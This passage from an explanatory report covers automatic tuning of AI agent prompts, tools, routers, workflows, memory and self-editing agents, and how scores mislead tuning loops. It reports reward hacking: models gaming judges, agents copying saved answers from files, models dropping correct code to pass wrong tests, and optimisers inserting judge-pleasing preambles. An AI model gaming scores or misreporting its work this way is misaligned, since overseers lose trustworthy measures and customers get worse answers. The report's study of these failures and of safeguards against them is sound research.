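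The gains were largest on HotpotQA and HoVer, where GEPA's feedback listed the missing documents. They were smaller on the two maths benchmarks and smallest on IFBench. Useful feedback probably explains part of this pattern. A customer's two-star rating gives the reflection model far less information than a list of missing documents, so the shop may not see gains this large.

The results table gives one score per method, with no range across repeated searches. The AIME-2025 test had 30 questions, each asked five times, so MIPROv2's drop from 27.3 to 20.0 is a difference of 11 answers out of 150. The researchers also chose GRPO's settings after trying several by hand, so someone else might get better results with it.

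The GEPA runs on GPT-4.1 mini cost $86 in total for the six benchmarks. Prompts tuned for one model can also help another to some extent. Those tuned for Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 mini's average by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts tuned on GPT-4.1 mini directly.

### When optimisation gains little

In *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026), Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht tested an optimiser that imitated PE2 and found no average benefit. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on 200 questions from each of six benchmarks. PE2, a method from Ye, Ahmed and colleagues' *Prompt Engineering a Prompt Engineer* (2023), builds on ProTeGi's written criticism.

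The plain prompt averaged 74.5%. Optimising it with 100, 200 and 300 examples gave averages of 74.1%, 74.3% and 74.0%. Putting the examples in the prompt worked better. Pasting all of them in front of each question gave up to 77.8%, and retrieving the five most similar ones for each question gave up to 78.3%. Krazius and colleagues ran significance tests only between the two best configurations on each benchmark and found no significant difference. They did not test the optimised prompt directly against the plain one, but the averages differed by at most half a point, or six answers out of 1,200.

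Several features of the experiment limited Krazius and colleagues' optimiser. The experiment had three rounds, and the same small model wrote the new prompts. The plain prompts also told GPT-4o-mini to answer without an explanation, and the optimiser had to preserve the output format. It may therefore have been unable to add phrases that led the model to work through the problem in steps, which produced much of the improvement in OPRO's GSM8K experiment. In that experiment, PaLM 2-L scored 34.0% with no instruction and 71.8% with "Let's think step by step."

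The gain also depends on the starting prompt. One of GEPA's starting prompts did little more than list the fields to read and produce, which left plenty of useful information to add. A company that has spent months on its prompt will probably gain less from the same method. One result, from a long prompt written by experts at Microsoft, points the other way, but it concerns the kind of edit as well as the starting point.

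### One rewrite can change everything

Small differences in wording can have large effects that a person reading the prompts would have no reason to predict. In tests by Yang and colleagues, PaLM 2-L scored 71.8% on GSM8K with "Let's think step by step" and 60.5% with "Let's solve the problem together". It scored 49.4% with "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step", which combines the two.

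Agrawal and colleagues deliberately produced a more extreme example by reversing GEPA's goal, so that it searched for additions that lowered the score without contradicting the task. The resulting prompt included remarks that honey never spoils and that dolphins sleep with one eye open. GPT-5 mini's accuracy on AIME-2025 fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model copied the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of filling in its answer.

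An optimiser that rewrites the whole prompt at once runs this risk with every sentence. *DLPO* (Peng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found that a prompt optimised with TextGrad could look entirely different after a single update. The researchers ran the same search on GSM8K three times, changing only the random seed, and report a variance of 20.8% between the results at the final step. On a counting task, the search had not settled by the end. The shop's loop could therefore end the month with a good prompt or a mediocre one depending on chance, even with the same customers and optimiser.

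### Limits on the size of an edit

Peng and colleagues borrowed several remedies from neural network training, where a learning rate controls the size of each step. Their textual learning rate caps the number of sentences the optimiser may add, delete or change in one update. If it proposes more changes, the system prompts it again to keep only the most important ones. With a cap of one, an update that adds the rule about looking up orders can't also delete the refund policy. If the score then falls, an engineer knows which sentence to check.

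Another remedy, textual dropout, leaves a random selection of sentences unchanged in each round. DLPO can also start with a high cap and lower it as the prompt improves, or show the optimiser its last three rounds of criticism so that it does not reverse direction after every batch.

The optimiser can still get stuck when every small edit makes things slightly worse. For this, Peng and colleagues use simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse prompt, with probability

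`exp(ΔE / T)`

where ΔE is the change in accuracy, a negative number in this case, and T is a "temperature" that falls over time. If accuracy drops by 2 points, ΔE is −0.02. At a temperature of 0.05 the search accepts the worse prompt about 67% of the time, and at 0.01 about 14% of the time. This makes sense for a search on saved cases. A loop that installs each accepted prompt straight away would be giving customers a version that it had just measured as worse.

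In experiments with three seeds, the cap and dropout together gave higher and steadier scores than TextGrad's ordinary updates, and annealing helped further on the counting task. Peng and colleagues report that the full method beat the previous best by 8.1%.

### Edits to one part of the prompt

*Local Prompt Optimization* (Jain and Chowdhary, 2025) limits where the optimiser may edit. A model first marks the words in the prompt that seem responsible for the errors, in stretches of no more than five words. The optimiser then rewrites the prompt with instructions to concentrate on the marked words. This step fits into existing methods, and Jain and Chowdhary added it to APE, ProTeGi and PE2.

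When GPT-3.5 Turbo answered questions and GPT-4o wrote prompts, the step raised scores by 1.5% on average on two sets of maths problems and by 2.3% on the 27 tasks of a reasoning benchmark. With the step, ProTeGi reached its best maths prompt in two rounds instead of four, but APE took four rounds instead of 2.5. The researchers acknowledge that local edits sometimes overfitted, with scores near 99% on the development cases.

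The most relevant test for a deployed system used one of Microsoft's own production prompts, for working out what a user wanted and choosing the right tool. Experts had written the prompt, which was about 8,000 tokens (words or parts of words) long, with separate sections for tools, classification and safety. Local edits improved its performance by 6%. This suggests that a carefully written prompt can still be improved, although the result comes from a single internal prompt and Jain and Chowdhary do not give the number of test cases.

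They also claim that editing one tool's instructions this way prevents performance on the other categories from getting worse, but they give no scores by category. The model's handling of refunds can change even if the text about refunds doesn't, because the model reads the whole prompt each time and a new sentence about deliveries can change how it interprets the rest.

The limit is also fairly loose, because it applies to the words that the model marks, not to the length of what replaces them. In one of their examples, the marked words were "think" and most of "step by step" in a five-word prompt, and the optimiser replaced them with two full sentences. Because the optimiser returns the complete prompt, it could alter unmarked text too. A company that needs its safety section to stay fixed could store that section separately and have ordinary software insert it after each rewrite.

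## How tools, routing, workflows and memory are tuned

Optimisers now edit the rest of the configuration as well as the prompt, and in a few laboratory systems they edit themselves. Much of the previous section applies to tool descriptions because they are text, but routers learn from numbers and workflows are usually programs.

### Tool descriptions and tool code

The model reads a tool's description before calling it and the tool's output afterwards. Suppose the shop describes one tool as "Looks up an order" and another as "Gets delivery information". When a customer asks where a sofa is, the model could reasonably call either, but only the delivery tool returns the van's position. An optimiser that finds calls to the wrong tool in the traces can change the delivery tool's description to "Use for the current location of an order that has left the warehouse."

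AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells this as a service. According to its developer documentation page *Recommendations*, a customer supplies each tool's name and current description along with traces of real sessions, which can be limited to those with low scores. A language model then writes new descriptions that should reduce confusion between tools. If the customer keeps the configuration in a versioned bundle, the service saves the result as a new version. AWS tells customers to review and test the output before applying it. A later section covers AWS's steps for testing and release.

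*AT-AT* (Ravichandran, Tripathi and colleagues at Netflix, 2026) lets an optimiser edit the tools' code as well. In one example, a telecom tool returns a phone line's data usage and its plan limit. A better version also returns the data remaining, so the model doesn't have to calculate it.

The optimiser in AT-AT is a coding agent, a language model that can search files and edit programs. It searches saved traces and their scores for recurring failures, then reads the tool's code to see whether the tool's description or its code is at fault. Software checks that the edited code is valid and that no other file has changed, and the coding agent gets up to five attempts to pass. AT-AT makes a single pass over old traces and returns the new tools without running the agent that uses them.

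Ravichandran and colleagues then measured the effect on a customer-service benchmark, with 30 attempts at each held-out task. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded. DRAFT is an earlier optimiser that edits only descriptions.

| Area | Original tools | AT-AT | AT-AT, descriptions only | DRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 52.2 | 59.2 | 51.3 | 53.5 |
| Retail | 77.0 | 74.7 | 74.1 | 75.5 |
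| Telecom | 29.5 | 36.8 | 31.2 | 25.6 |

Of these changes, only AT-AT's gain and DRAFT's loss in telecom were statistically significant. DRAFT normally experiments with live tools, but Ravichandran and colleagues ran it once on saved traces, so it may do better in its usual form. In retail, the area closest to the furniture shop, all seven optimised toolsets scored below the original, though none significantly. The descriptions-only version did much worse than full AT-AT in airline and telecom, which suggests that what a tool returns matters at least as much as how its description reads. However, the descriptions-only version also received the traces in a less direct form, which may explain part of the gap.

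A prompt usually belongs to one agent, but many agents can share a tool. If the optimiser learns from support chats that a shop's order lookup should return only the delivery date, the accounting agent that uses the same tool loses the price. Ravichandran and colleagues therefore instructed the optimiser to prefer edits that generalise. When they tuned the tools on traces from five different models, average success across the five rose by 1.7 points on airline tasks and 2.6 on retail tasks but fell by 0.8 on telecom tasks. None of these differences was significant, so the researchers have yet to show a reliable gain for a mixed group of agents.

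They also tuned the descriptions on three of Netflix's internal tool servers, and the average cost of a session fell on all three. With the engineering guidance server, the agent completed 8 of 11 held-out tasks, up from 6. With the developer tools server, it completed 8 of 10 both before and after, but a judge's mark for the content of its answers fell from 88 to 80. With the server that searches workplace chat, the average reward rose from 22 to 35, although the agent completed none of the five tasks with either version. The reward gave partial credit for tool calls that ran without errors, and errors had halved. An automatic loop that used this reward to measure quality would have kept the change.

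### New tools and shorter tool lists

Optimisers can also create new tools. In *Optimizing Agentic Workflows using Meta-tools*, Abuzakuk, Kermarrec and colleagues (2026) search traces for recurring sequences of calls and bundle each sequence into one tool. In the shop, "find the customer, find the order, get the delivery date" would become a single call. On two benchmarks this cut the number of model calls by up to 11.9% and raised the success rate by up to 4.2 points. The number of calls falls because the model no longer reasons between the steps, but this also means it can't notice a problem there. If a bundle ended with a refund, the model could no longer read the order first and see that the customer had already received one.

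Some agents change their tools in the middle of a task. Ren and colleagues describe Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while repairing software. This leaves little opportunity for an acceptance gate to check each new version before the agent uses it.

As an agent gains tools, their descriptions take up more of the text that the model must read at each step. *TRACER* (Kher, DK and colleagues, 2026) uses recorded sequences of tool calls and the context of the current task to predict which tools the agent will need next, and shows it only those. When shown 5 of 128 tools, GPT-5.4 picked the right one 4.7 percentage points more often and read 80% less text per step. Across six environments and four models, accuracy improved in 21 of 24 combinations and fell by at most 2.2 points in the other three.

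The risk is that the agent cannot call a tool it isn't shown. A tool for reporting a dangerous product fault might be used once in ten thousand conversations, so a ranking based on past calls would place it low. If the shop kept updating the ranking from new traces, a tool that was no longer shown would get no new calls to raise its rank.

### Routers and cascades

Many companies have access to several models at very different prices. The survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) distinguishes two ways to use them. A router picks one model based on the question, before any answer exists. A cascade sends the question to a cheap model first, then to a stronger one if the answer seems inadequate. Tuning a router means changing its estimates of how well each model handles each kind of question.

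To weigh quality against price, a router needs a single score for each choice. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback*, use

`r = w_q × q − w_c × min(c / τ, 1)`

Here q is the quality of the answer, from 0 to 1, and c is its cost. The weights w_q and w_c add up to 1 and set the relative importance of quality and cost. The cap τ puts cost on the same 0-to-1 scale as quality.

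Suppose the shop has a small model that costs $0.001 per question and a large one that costs $0.02. It divides each cost by τ = $0.04, then weights quality by w_q = 0.8 and cost by w_c = 0.2. For a question about a delivery date, the router predicts a quality of 0.90 from the small model and 0.95 from the large one. The small model scores 0.8 × 0.90 − 0.2 × 0.025 = 0.715, and the large one scores 0.8 × 0.95 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.66, so the small model answers. For a complicated warranty question, the router predicts 0.40 and 0.85. The scores are then 0.315 and 0.58, so the large model answers. At these prices and weights, the large model scores higher whenever its predicted quality exceeds the small model's by more than about 0.12.

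The weights matter as much as the predictions. If the shop weighted cost and quality equally, the warranty question would score 0.188 with the small model and 0.175 with the large one, so it would go to the small model. Customers with warranty problems would then get answers less than half as good, even though no prompt had changed.

In a cascade, the small model answers every question and the large one answers some of them again. If the shop's cascade sends 30% of questions to the large model, the average cost per question is $0.001 + 0.3 × $0.02 = $0.007, about a third of the cost of always using the large model. Quality depends on the check between the two models, because any bad answer that passes it goes to the customer. The check uses a confidence threshold, which a later section covers.

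Researchers had built influential versions of both designs by 2024. FrugalGPT, as Moslem and Kelleher describe it, tries a fixed list of models in order. A small scoring model rates each answer's reliability, and the system returns the first answer that clears the threshold for its place in the list. RouteLLM predicts whether people would prefer a strong model's answer to a weak model's. Its training data came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare pairs of answers, and from further comparisons made by a judge. On a set of conversation tasks, its best version closed half the quality gap between the weak model, Mixtral 8x7B, and GPT-4 by sending 13.4% of the questions to GPT-4, compared with 49% when questions were assigned at random.

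Both systems learn before deployment and then stay fixed, so they go out of date as providers change their models. RouteLLM's routers carry over to new pairs of models without retraining, but according to *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026), they carry over less well as the quality gaps between the new models correspond less closely to those between the old ones.

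### Feedback from the chosen model only

A router that keeps learning in deployment avoids this staleness, but it gets feedback only on the model it chose. When the small model answers a customer, the shop finds out how good that answer was but not what the large model would have written. Researchers call this partial feedback, or bandit feedback, after the gambler who learns the payout of only the slot machine he plays.

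The router therefore tends to correct overestimates of a model's quality, but an underestimate can persist because the router stops sending that model the questions that would correct it. Suppose the small model's true success rate on a certain kind of warranty question is 80%, and the large model's is 85%. By the formula above, with w_q at 0.8, the small model is the better choice. But in its first three attempts, the small model gives only one good answer, which happens about one time in ten. The router now estimates its quality at 33% and sends all such questions to the large model. The small model gets no further questions of this kind, so the estimate stays at 33% and the shop overpays indefinitely. If the small model had instead given three good answers out of three, the router would have kept using it and the estimate would have fallen towards 80%.

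Prompt tuning is less prone to a comparable fault, because a loop can run the old and new prompts on the same saved questions. A router can avoid the fault by exploring, which means deliberately sending some questions to models it currently rates lower. ProTeGi's rule for allocating test runs explores by giving a bonus to options with few trials. In a live system, however, exploring gives some customers an answer from a model that the router expects to do worse.

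Wei and colleagues trained a router, BaRP, under this restriction by taking benchmark records that included every model's answer and hiding all but the chosen one. Averaged over eight tasks, BaRP scored 70.8 at $0.47 per thousand questions. The largest model scored 68.5 at $3.29, and the smallest 32.5 at $0.05. BaRP's lead over the largest model came almost entirely from two sets of factual questions. On the other six tasks, the two were within 1.3 points of each other, so the main benefit was the lower price. During training, BaRP chose models at random, with probabilities that changed as it learned. In use, it always picks the model it rates highest, so the results don't show how it would behave if it kept learning from live customers.

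Researchers are also trying to learn more from each question. In *Correlation-Aware Contextual Bandits with Surrogate Rewards for LLM Routing* (2026), the router sees the real result for the chosen model and predicted results for some of the others. This should speed up learning, but it also introduces any errors in the predictions. In *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* (2026), feedback is scarcer. Human ratings and strong judges are expensive, so the system can score only a few answers and must choose which ones. The choice was worth making in the paper's data, where no model beat the others more than a third of the time.

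### A router in public use

The best-known router that learned from live use was part of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. It sent each ChatGPT question to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, the company continuously trained the router on signals such as when users switched models, which responses they preferred, and whether answers were correct.

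Users complained within days. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI brought back an older model for paying users and said it had fixed faulty routing. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, citing WIRED, reported that OpenAI later removed the router for free users and $5 subscribers, who then got the fastest and cheapest model by default. The Decoder's explanation was that most people did not want to wait for a reasoning model. If so, the training signals would have been hard to interpret, because someone who switches away from a slow model may be satisfied with its answers but unwilling to wait for them.

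### How routers fail

A router can score well by sending almost every question to the same model. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026) describes three trained routers that each picked the correct model for about 79.3% of 3,000 test questions. They had learned to pick the smallest model almost every time, and it was the correct choice for 79.3% of the questions. On medical exam questions, this produced 39.2% correct answers, compared with about 83% if the best model had been chosen for each question.

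Routers can also overuse expensive models. Moslem and Kelleher report a study in which several routers chose the most expensive model more often as the budget grew, even where a cheaper one would have done. The routers had learned to predict a score for each model, and when two predictions were nearly equal, a small error could change the choice. More elaborate designs don't seem to help much. In *The Routing Plateau* (2026), twelve of the routers compared scored between 0.804 and 0.821 at one setting, and a simple method that looks up similar past questions scored 0.821.

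A router that sends a simple question to a strong model wastes money, while one that sends a hard question to a weak model can give a customer wrong advice. Moslem and Kelleher cite evidence that some routers send jailbreak attempts, which are messages designed to get round a model's safety training, to weaker and less safe models. They also warn that a router which learns from deployment can entrench early biases. For example, if the small model handles Portuguese poorly and the router favours low cost, Portuguese-speaking customers could get worse service without anyone intending it.

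### The order of the steps

*From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (2026) defines a workflow as an executable arrangement of steps such as model calls, tool use, information retrieval and verification. *Learning to Configure Agentic AI Systems* (2026) lists nine common workflow patterns. The simplest is a single model call. Another uses separate calls to reason about the question, check the reasoning and write the answer. A third makes several independent attempts and takes a majority vote. If three attempts are each right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. Attempts by the same model often share mistakes, so the real gain is usually smaller.

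An optimiser that tunes a workflow edits a program, usually guided by the finished system's score on test tasks. Two methods from 2024 established this approach. In ADAS, a language model writes new agents as code, one after another. AFlow also represents workflows as code. *BayesFlow* (2026) explains that conditions, loops and parallel branches can connect the model calls in this code. AFlow uses Monte Carlo tree search to build a tree of workflows. It picks a promising one, has a language model modify it, scores the new version, and uses the result to decide where to search next. If a line of changes stops helping, the search can return to an earlier workflow and try something else.

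A score for the whole workflow doesn't show which step caused a failure. *JudgeFlow* (2026) argues that searching without this information can waste effort on changes with little effect, and it uses a judge to identify the block that needs work. *FlowBank* (2026) builds a small set of complementary workflows in advance and chooses one for each question, rather than looking for a single best workflow. *CB-Orchestrator* (2026) also treats the choice of workflow as a bandit problem, which would expose it to the same lasting pessimism as a router.

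Workflow edits can remove a safeguard without lowering the score. Suppose the shop's workflow checks a customer's identity before it changes a delivery address, and the check matters in one conversation in a thousand. A set of 50 test questions has only about a 5% chance of including such a case. If it doesn't, a workflow without the check would score the same and cost less, so a gate that takes cost into account would install it. An engineer might notice that a new prompt lacks a sentence about identity checks, but would find it harder to notice a missing branch in several hundred lines of generated code.

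### Notes from past sessions

Memory is the stored text that an agent carries from one session to the next. In May 2026 Anthropic introduced dreaming, a feature for agents that run on its platform, as a research preview. *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes it as a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and stored notes, extracts patterns, and reorganises the notes. The patterns include recurring mistakes, methods several agents have settled on, and preferences a team shares. Developers can let dreaming update the memory automatically or review its changes first.

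Dreaming might go through a week of the shop's conversations and find that the order lookup fails whenever a customer types a space in the order number. It would add a note to memory to remove spaces, and every agent with access to that memory would benefit the next day.

Anthropic reports that Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers, saw completion rates rise about sixfold in its tests. Anthropic doesn't give the number of tasks or the starting rate, but the starting rate must have been below about 17%, since a completion rate can't exceed 100%. The agents may have been failing because of a few obstacles, such as awkward file types, that a short note could help them get past.

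Anthropic's announcement does not mention a score that the revised memory has to beat. The revisions are based on patterns that recur across sessions, which are a weaker guide than a test result. If the shop's agents often close difficult complaints by offering a credit, a note might record this as good practice. The agents would then offer more credits, and the pattern would be even more common at the next review.

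A bad note is hard to detect by testing. Every test question uses the system prompt, but many memory systems add a note only when it seems relevant, so a bad note about returns from Northern Ireland would have no effect on 50 questions about other subjects. Reorganising notes can also lose information. A system might merge "Offer free collection" and "do not offer free collection on mattresses" into one note that leaves out the exception, and the shop would need the old version to see what was lost.

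### An optimiser that edits itself

In the loops described so far, the program that proposes changes stays the same. The main line of research on changing that program starts from Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is an improvement. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) replaces the proof with test results. It starts from one coding agent, which edits its own code to produce new versions. The system tests these versions and stores them in an archive. Later rounds can start from any stored version, so a mediocre version with one useful change can still lead to successful ones.

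Self-editing works for coding agents because it takes the same skill as their job. An agent that got better at answering furniture questions would not necessarily get better at rewriting its own code. The Darwin Gödel Machine cannot edit the step that reviews past results and writes the instruction for the next change.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made that part editable. The system, from Meta and several universities, is a single program containing a task agent, which does the job, and a meta agent, which proposes changes. The meta agent can rewrite any part of that program, including itself, but the underlying language model stays fixed. Each round goes as follows.

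1. Software picks a parent from the archive. Agents with higher scores and fewer working offspring have a better chance.
2. The parent's meta agent reads the code and earlier results, and produces a modified copy.
3. The copy attempts a small set of tasks, and a larger set if it does well enough.
4. The copy joins the archive.

Zhang and colleagues ran each method five times and reported the median score on test tasks. The coding score is the share of programming tasks solved, and the paper review score is the share of correct predictions about whether a conference accepted a paper. In the robot test, the agent writes a reward function, a formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot's movements during training. The agent's score depends on how high the trained robot raises its body.

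| Test | Starting agent | Darwin Gödel Machine | Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.084 | 0.307 | not needed | 0.267 |
| Paper review | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.590 | 0.710 |
| Robot rewards | 0.060 | 0.0 | 0.348 | 0.372 |

On coding, the hyperagents did about as well as the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose starting agent had scored 0.142. On the other two tests, they clearly beat its unadapted version, but their lead over the version people adapted by hand was not statistically significant.

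The rise from 0.0 to 0.710 in paper review overstates the improvement in judgement. Zhang and colleagues point out that the starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format. In their logs, an agent that accepted 94% of papers was right 52% of the time, so almost any agent that used the correct format could expect to score around 0.5. An existing reviewer built by other researchers scored 0.630, within the uncertainty range of the hyperagents' result (0.590 to 0.750).

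A separate experiment provides the evidence that the improving part itself got better. Zhang and colleagues took meta agents that had developed on paper review and robot rewards and had them improve an agent for a new job, grading solutions to olympiad maths problems. Starting from the same task agent and given the same 50 rounds, the original meta agent had a median gain of 0.0 and the evolved ones 0.620. This is close to the swap test that Chen and colleagues propose. Here too the task agent began at zero because of its output format, so some of the gain may come from a better ability to fix formatting. The advantage also shrank over time when the meta agents could keep changing. After 200 rounds, runs from the evolved hyperagents reached 0.640 and runs from the original one reached 0.610, which was not a significant difference.

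Gains were smaller when the starting point was strong. The system raised the accuracy of a maths grader built by specialists from 0.561 to 0.601 on the full benchmark.

The evolved meta agents had written useful tools for themselves, including a program that tracked scores across generations and a memory of what had worked. According to one note, generation 55 was the most accurate at paper review but too harsh, and a later correction had made the reviews too lenient.

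An edit to the meta agent can leave the current answers unchanged and affect only later candidates, so testing the current answers cannot show whether the edit helped or did damage. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine that Ren and colleagues describe, therefore also judges an agent by how well its descendants perform. This takes many more test runs than comparing two prompts.

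Hyperagents are laboratory research. Zhang and colleagues ran the generated code in isolated containers with time limits and no general internet access. They also hid the test tasks from the agents and published the logs. They note that hiding the test tasks does not stop an agent from exploiting flaws in the training score. In the main experiments, the agents could not edit the scoring or the rule for choosing parents, though early trials let them rewrite that rule. According to The Decoder's *Meta's hyperagents improve at tasks and improve at improving*, the rules they produced beat random selection but not the rule the researchers had designed by hand.

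## How the quality measure misleads the loop

Whichever part of the configuration a loop edits, it keeps the edits that raise a score. The score stands in for something the company can't measure directly. The furniture shop wants customers to get correct answers and to buy from it again, but it can't check that for every conversation by the end of the week, so it uses star ratings or a judge's marks. These usually agree with what the shop wants, but a loop that keeps whatever scores highest will tend to accumulate edits that raise the score without advancing the shop's goals.

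### Selecting for error

Any score has two parts:

`score = true quality + error`

The error is everything that changes the score without changing the quality of the work. It includes chance, such as which questions happened to be in the test, and consistent bias, such as a judge giving higher marks to replies that contain an apology.

Suppose the optimiser writes many candidates whose true quality varies with a standard deviation of 3 points. The error varies independently with a standard deviation of 4 points, and both follow bell curves. On average, error then makes up this share of a candidate's lead over the average candidate:

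`4² / (3² + 4²) = 16 / 25 = 64%`

A candidate that scores 10 points above average can therefore be expected to have a real advantage of 3.6 points and a score that is 6.4 points too high. Choosing it is still better than choosing at random, but the dashboard shows nearly three times the real gain.

A longer test reduces the effect of luck on scores. With 5,000 questions instead of 50, that effect would be about a tenth as large, but the effect of the judge's habits would stay the same. Suppose one candidate prompt makes the assistant look up orders, which raises true quality by 4 points. Another adds an apology to every reply, which doesn't help the customer but earns 6 extra points from the judge. The apology prompt scores higher, and a longer test only makes the loop more certain to choose it.

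Scoring errors mislead the optimiser when they favour some candidates over others. An error that is the same for every candidate does no harm, because adding 5 points to every score leaves the order unchanged. An optimiser that receives the judge's written feedback also gets clues about which wording the judge's errors favour.

### More searching, worse results

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives a small worked example of how this plays out as the search continues. A model can write five different replies:

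| Reply | How often the model writes it | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 |

For the three common replies, which make up 96% of the output, the score is within 0.1 of the true quality, so anyone who checked the measure on a few typical replies would probably approve it. The two rare replies get the highest scores even though they are mediocre or bad.

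Now suppose that the system writes several drafts and sends the one with the highest score. These are the average results by Wahi's formula:

| Drafts per reply | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

With eight drafts, the system usually finds the good reply c. With 100, it nearly always finds d or e, and customers are slightly worse off than with a single draft. The score rises all the way down the table, so the shop could not use it to decide when to stop.

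True quality can fall without rising first. Wahi also tries a measure that overrates the most common reply (labelled "a"), which is worthless. With this measure, true quality starts falling at the first extra draft.

### Reward hacking without training

Researchers first studied reward hacking mainly in reinforcement learning, where training changes the weights. In 2024 two groups showed that it can also happen with fixed weights, while a model revises its work in response to feedback. They called this in-context reward hacking.

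Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, took 23 college application essays through five rounds of editing. In each round, a language model acting as judge marked the essay from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements, and the same model, acting as author, rewrote it. Three people also graded each version by the same criteria, with different graders for each version of an essay.

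With GPT-3.5, the judge's marks rose and stayed high, while the human marks stalled and then fell in the last round. The two kept rising together only for grammar and punctuation. A copy of the judge that was given each essay without the history produced marks close to the human ones, so poor grading by GPT-3.5 doesn't explain the gap on its own. The gap appeared when the author and judge were given the same earlier rounds, and was no longer statistically significant when one was given more rounds than the other. Pan and colleagues suspect that two copies of one model with the same context misinterpret the criteria in the same way.

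With GPT-4, the judge's marks were still too high, but the human marks rose in the later rounds. The experiment was small and both models are now old. Still, it gives the shop an easy precaution, which is to have the judge mark each reply without seeing the optimiser's history.

The other 2024 paper, *Feedback Loops with Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* by Alexander Pan, Erik Jones and others, examined side effects. It reports that when a model revised tweets to get more engagement, the tweets also became more toxic. Simulated users did the rating.

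Newer models still have the problem. Chen, Chen and colleagues (*COBALT*, 2026) gave models false test results while the models were writing programs. In one example, a model's first program passed every correct test but failed a test whose expected answer was wrong. The model changed the program to pass that test, and the new version failed most of the 16 hidden tests. Both open and proprietary models gave up correct programs in this way. Training on examples with false feedback reduced the problem but did not remove it.

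### Judge errors in working loops

These experiments followed a single essay or program. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026) reports on months of running prompt-tuning loops for contract analysis, legal compliance and code review. The paper sorts the failures into four classes, by whether the fault lay in the judge, the software around it, the reference answers, or the optimiser's response to the score. It gives the number of failure types as eleven but describes twelve.

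When the judge itself erred, it was usually too lenient. It gave a program that would crash a server by using up its memory 4 out of 5 for robustness, while a human expert gave it 1. It praised another program's error handling as defensive, though the program discarded every error message and contained working passwords. But it was too harsh on an agent that reported an illegal three-year term in a contract, marking it wrong for not reporting a stray semicolon instead.

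In one case, the software that collected the judge's marks misled the loop. The loop was tuning the judge's prompt to bring its marks closer to the experts', and the optimiser replaced the whole list of criteria with a placeholder. The judge's output then contained no marks, and the software filled each gap with a 3. Because the experts' marks tended to be near 3, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the loop installed the broken prompt. Only a human audit caught the problem.

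Wrong reference answers did the most direct damage. A fault in the data pipeline had labelled some defective contracts as acceptable, including one that lacked required tax clauses. The agent flagged the missing clauses and lost marks for it. The optimiser treated the flag as a mistake and deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt, which caused errors in the review of every later contract that needed those rules.

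The fourth class is reward hacking. In early runs, agents could open files, and some found saved results that included the expected answers. They copied the answers and scored 47 out of 47. Without access to files, the same setup scored 68.1%.

In the other case, the optimiser raised the pass rate without breaking any rules. One of the loop's measures was a judge's score for how closely the agent's explanation of a problem matched a human reviewer's. The optimiser rewrote the prompt so that every explanation began with a fixed preamble full of terms the judge rewarded. The pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision in finding problems did not change.

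A real improvement could have produced the same jump on the dashboard. The shop would see a similar jump if its judge rewarded the phrase "I have checked your order" and the optimiser added it to every reply, even when the assistant hadn't checked.

### Tuning the judge

One remedy is to improve the judge, which Wahi tried on the code reviews. The team tuned the judge's prompt on 15 folders of code until its marks were identical to the human ones 80% of the time. On the full set of 54 folders, the judge gave identical marks 51.9% of the time with the same prompt.

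Those percentages are 12 of 15 folders and 28 of 54. If the 54 include the 15 tuning folders, and the judge did equally well on them both times, it matched only 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Wahi acknowledges a second flaw in the comparison. People marked only 15 of the 54 folders, and a model tuned to imitate them marked the rest, so part of the fall could come from the change of marker.

In the first five rounds, the team tried stricter definitions, caps on the marks for known defects, and a step for checking the reasoning. None of these beat the original 46.3% agreement. The sixth round left the criteria alone and made the judge write its reasons before its mark, and agreement rose from 42.6% to 51.9%. When a model writes the mark first, it produces reasons to fit that mark.

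Wahi treats this as the one change that worked. It is sensible and easy to make, but it gained five folders out of 54 over the previous round and only three over the original prompt. Wahi says that repeated runs usually differ by no more than one case, which suggests the gain wasn't just chance. Still, it might not carry over to other code, and all the loops used models from a single family.

### Checks that a judge cannot overrule

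Wahi keeps the judge, because nothing else can mark free text at this scale, but takes away its final say. A second model, which the paper calls the Teacher, reviews each proposed edit. Fixed rules in ordinary code can reject the edit even if the Teacher approves:

```
apply edit p  if  M(p) = 1 and T(p) = 1
keep edit p   if  R(S + p) ≥ R(S)
```

M is 1 if the edit passes every mechanical check, T is 1 if the Teacher accepts it, S is the current prompt, and R is the pass rate on the cases used for tuning. The arrangement has five layers.

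1. Agents under test run in a sealed environment, with no files in which to find answers.
2. The models that diagnose failures, write edits and review them receive only the text they need and cannot install anything.
3. Code limits the number of edits and new examples. It also rejects any edit that tells the agent to read files or run commands, or that changes the required output format.
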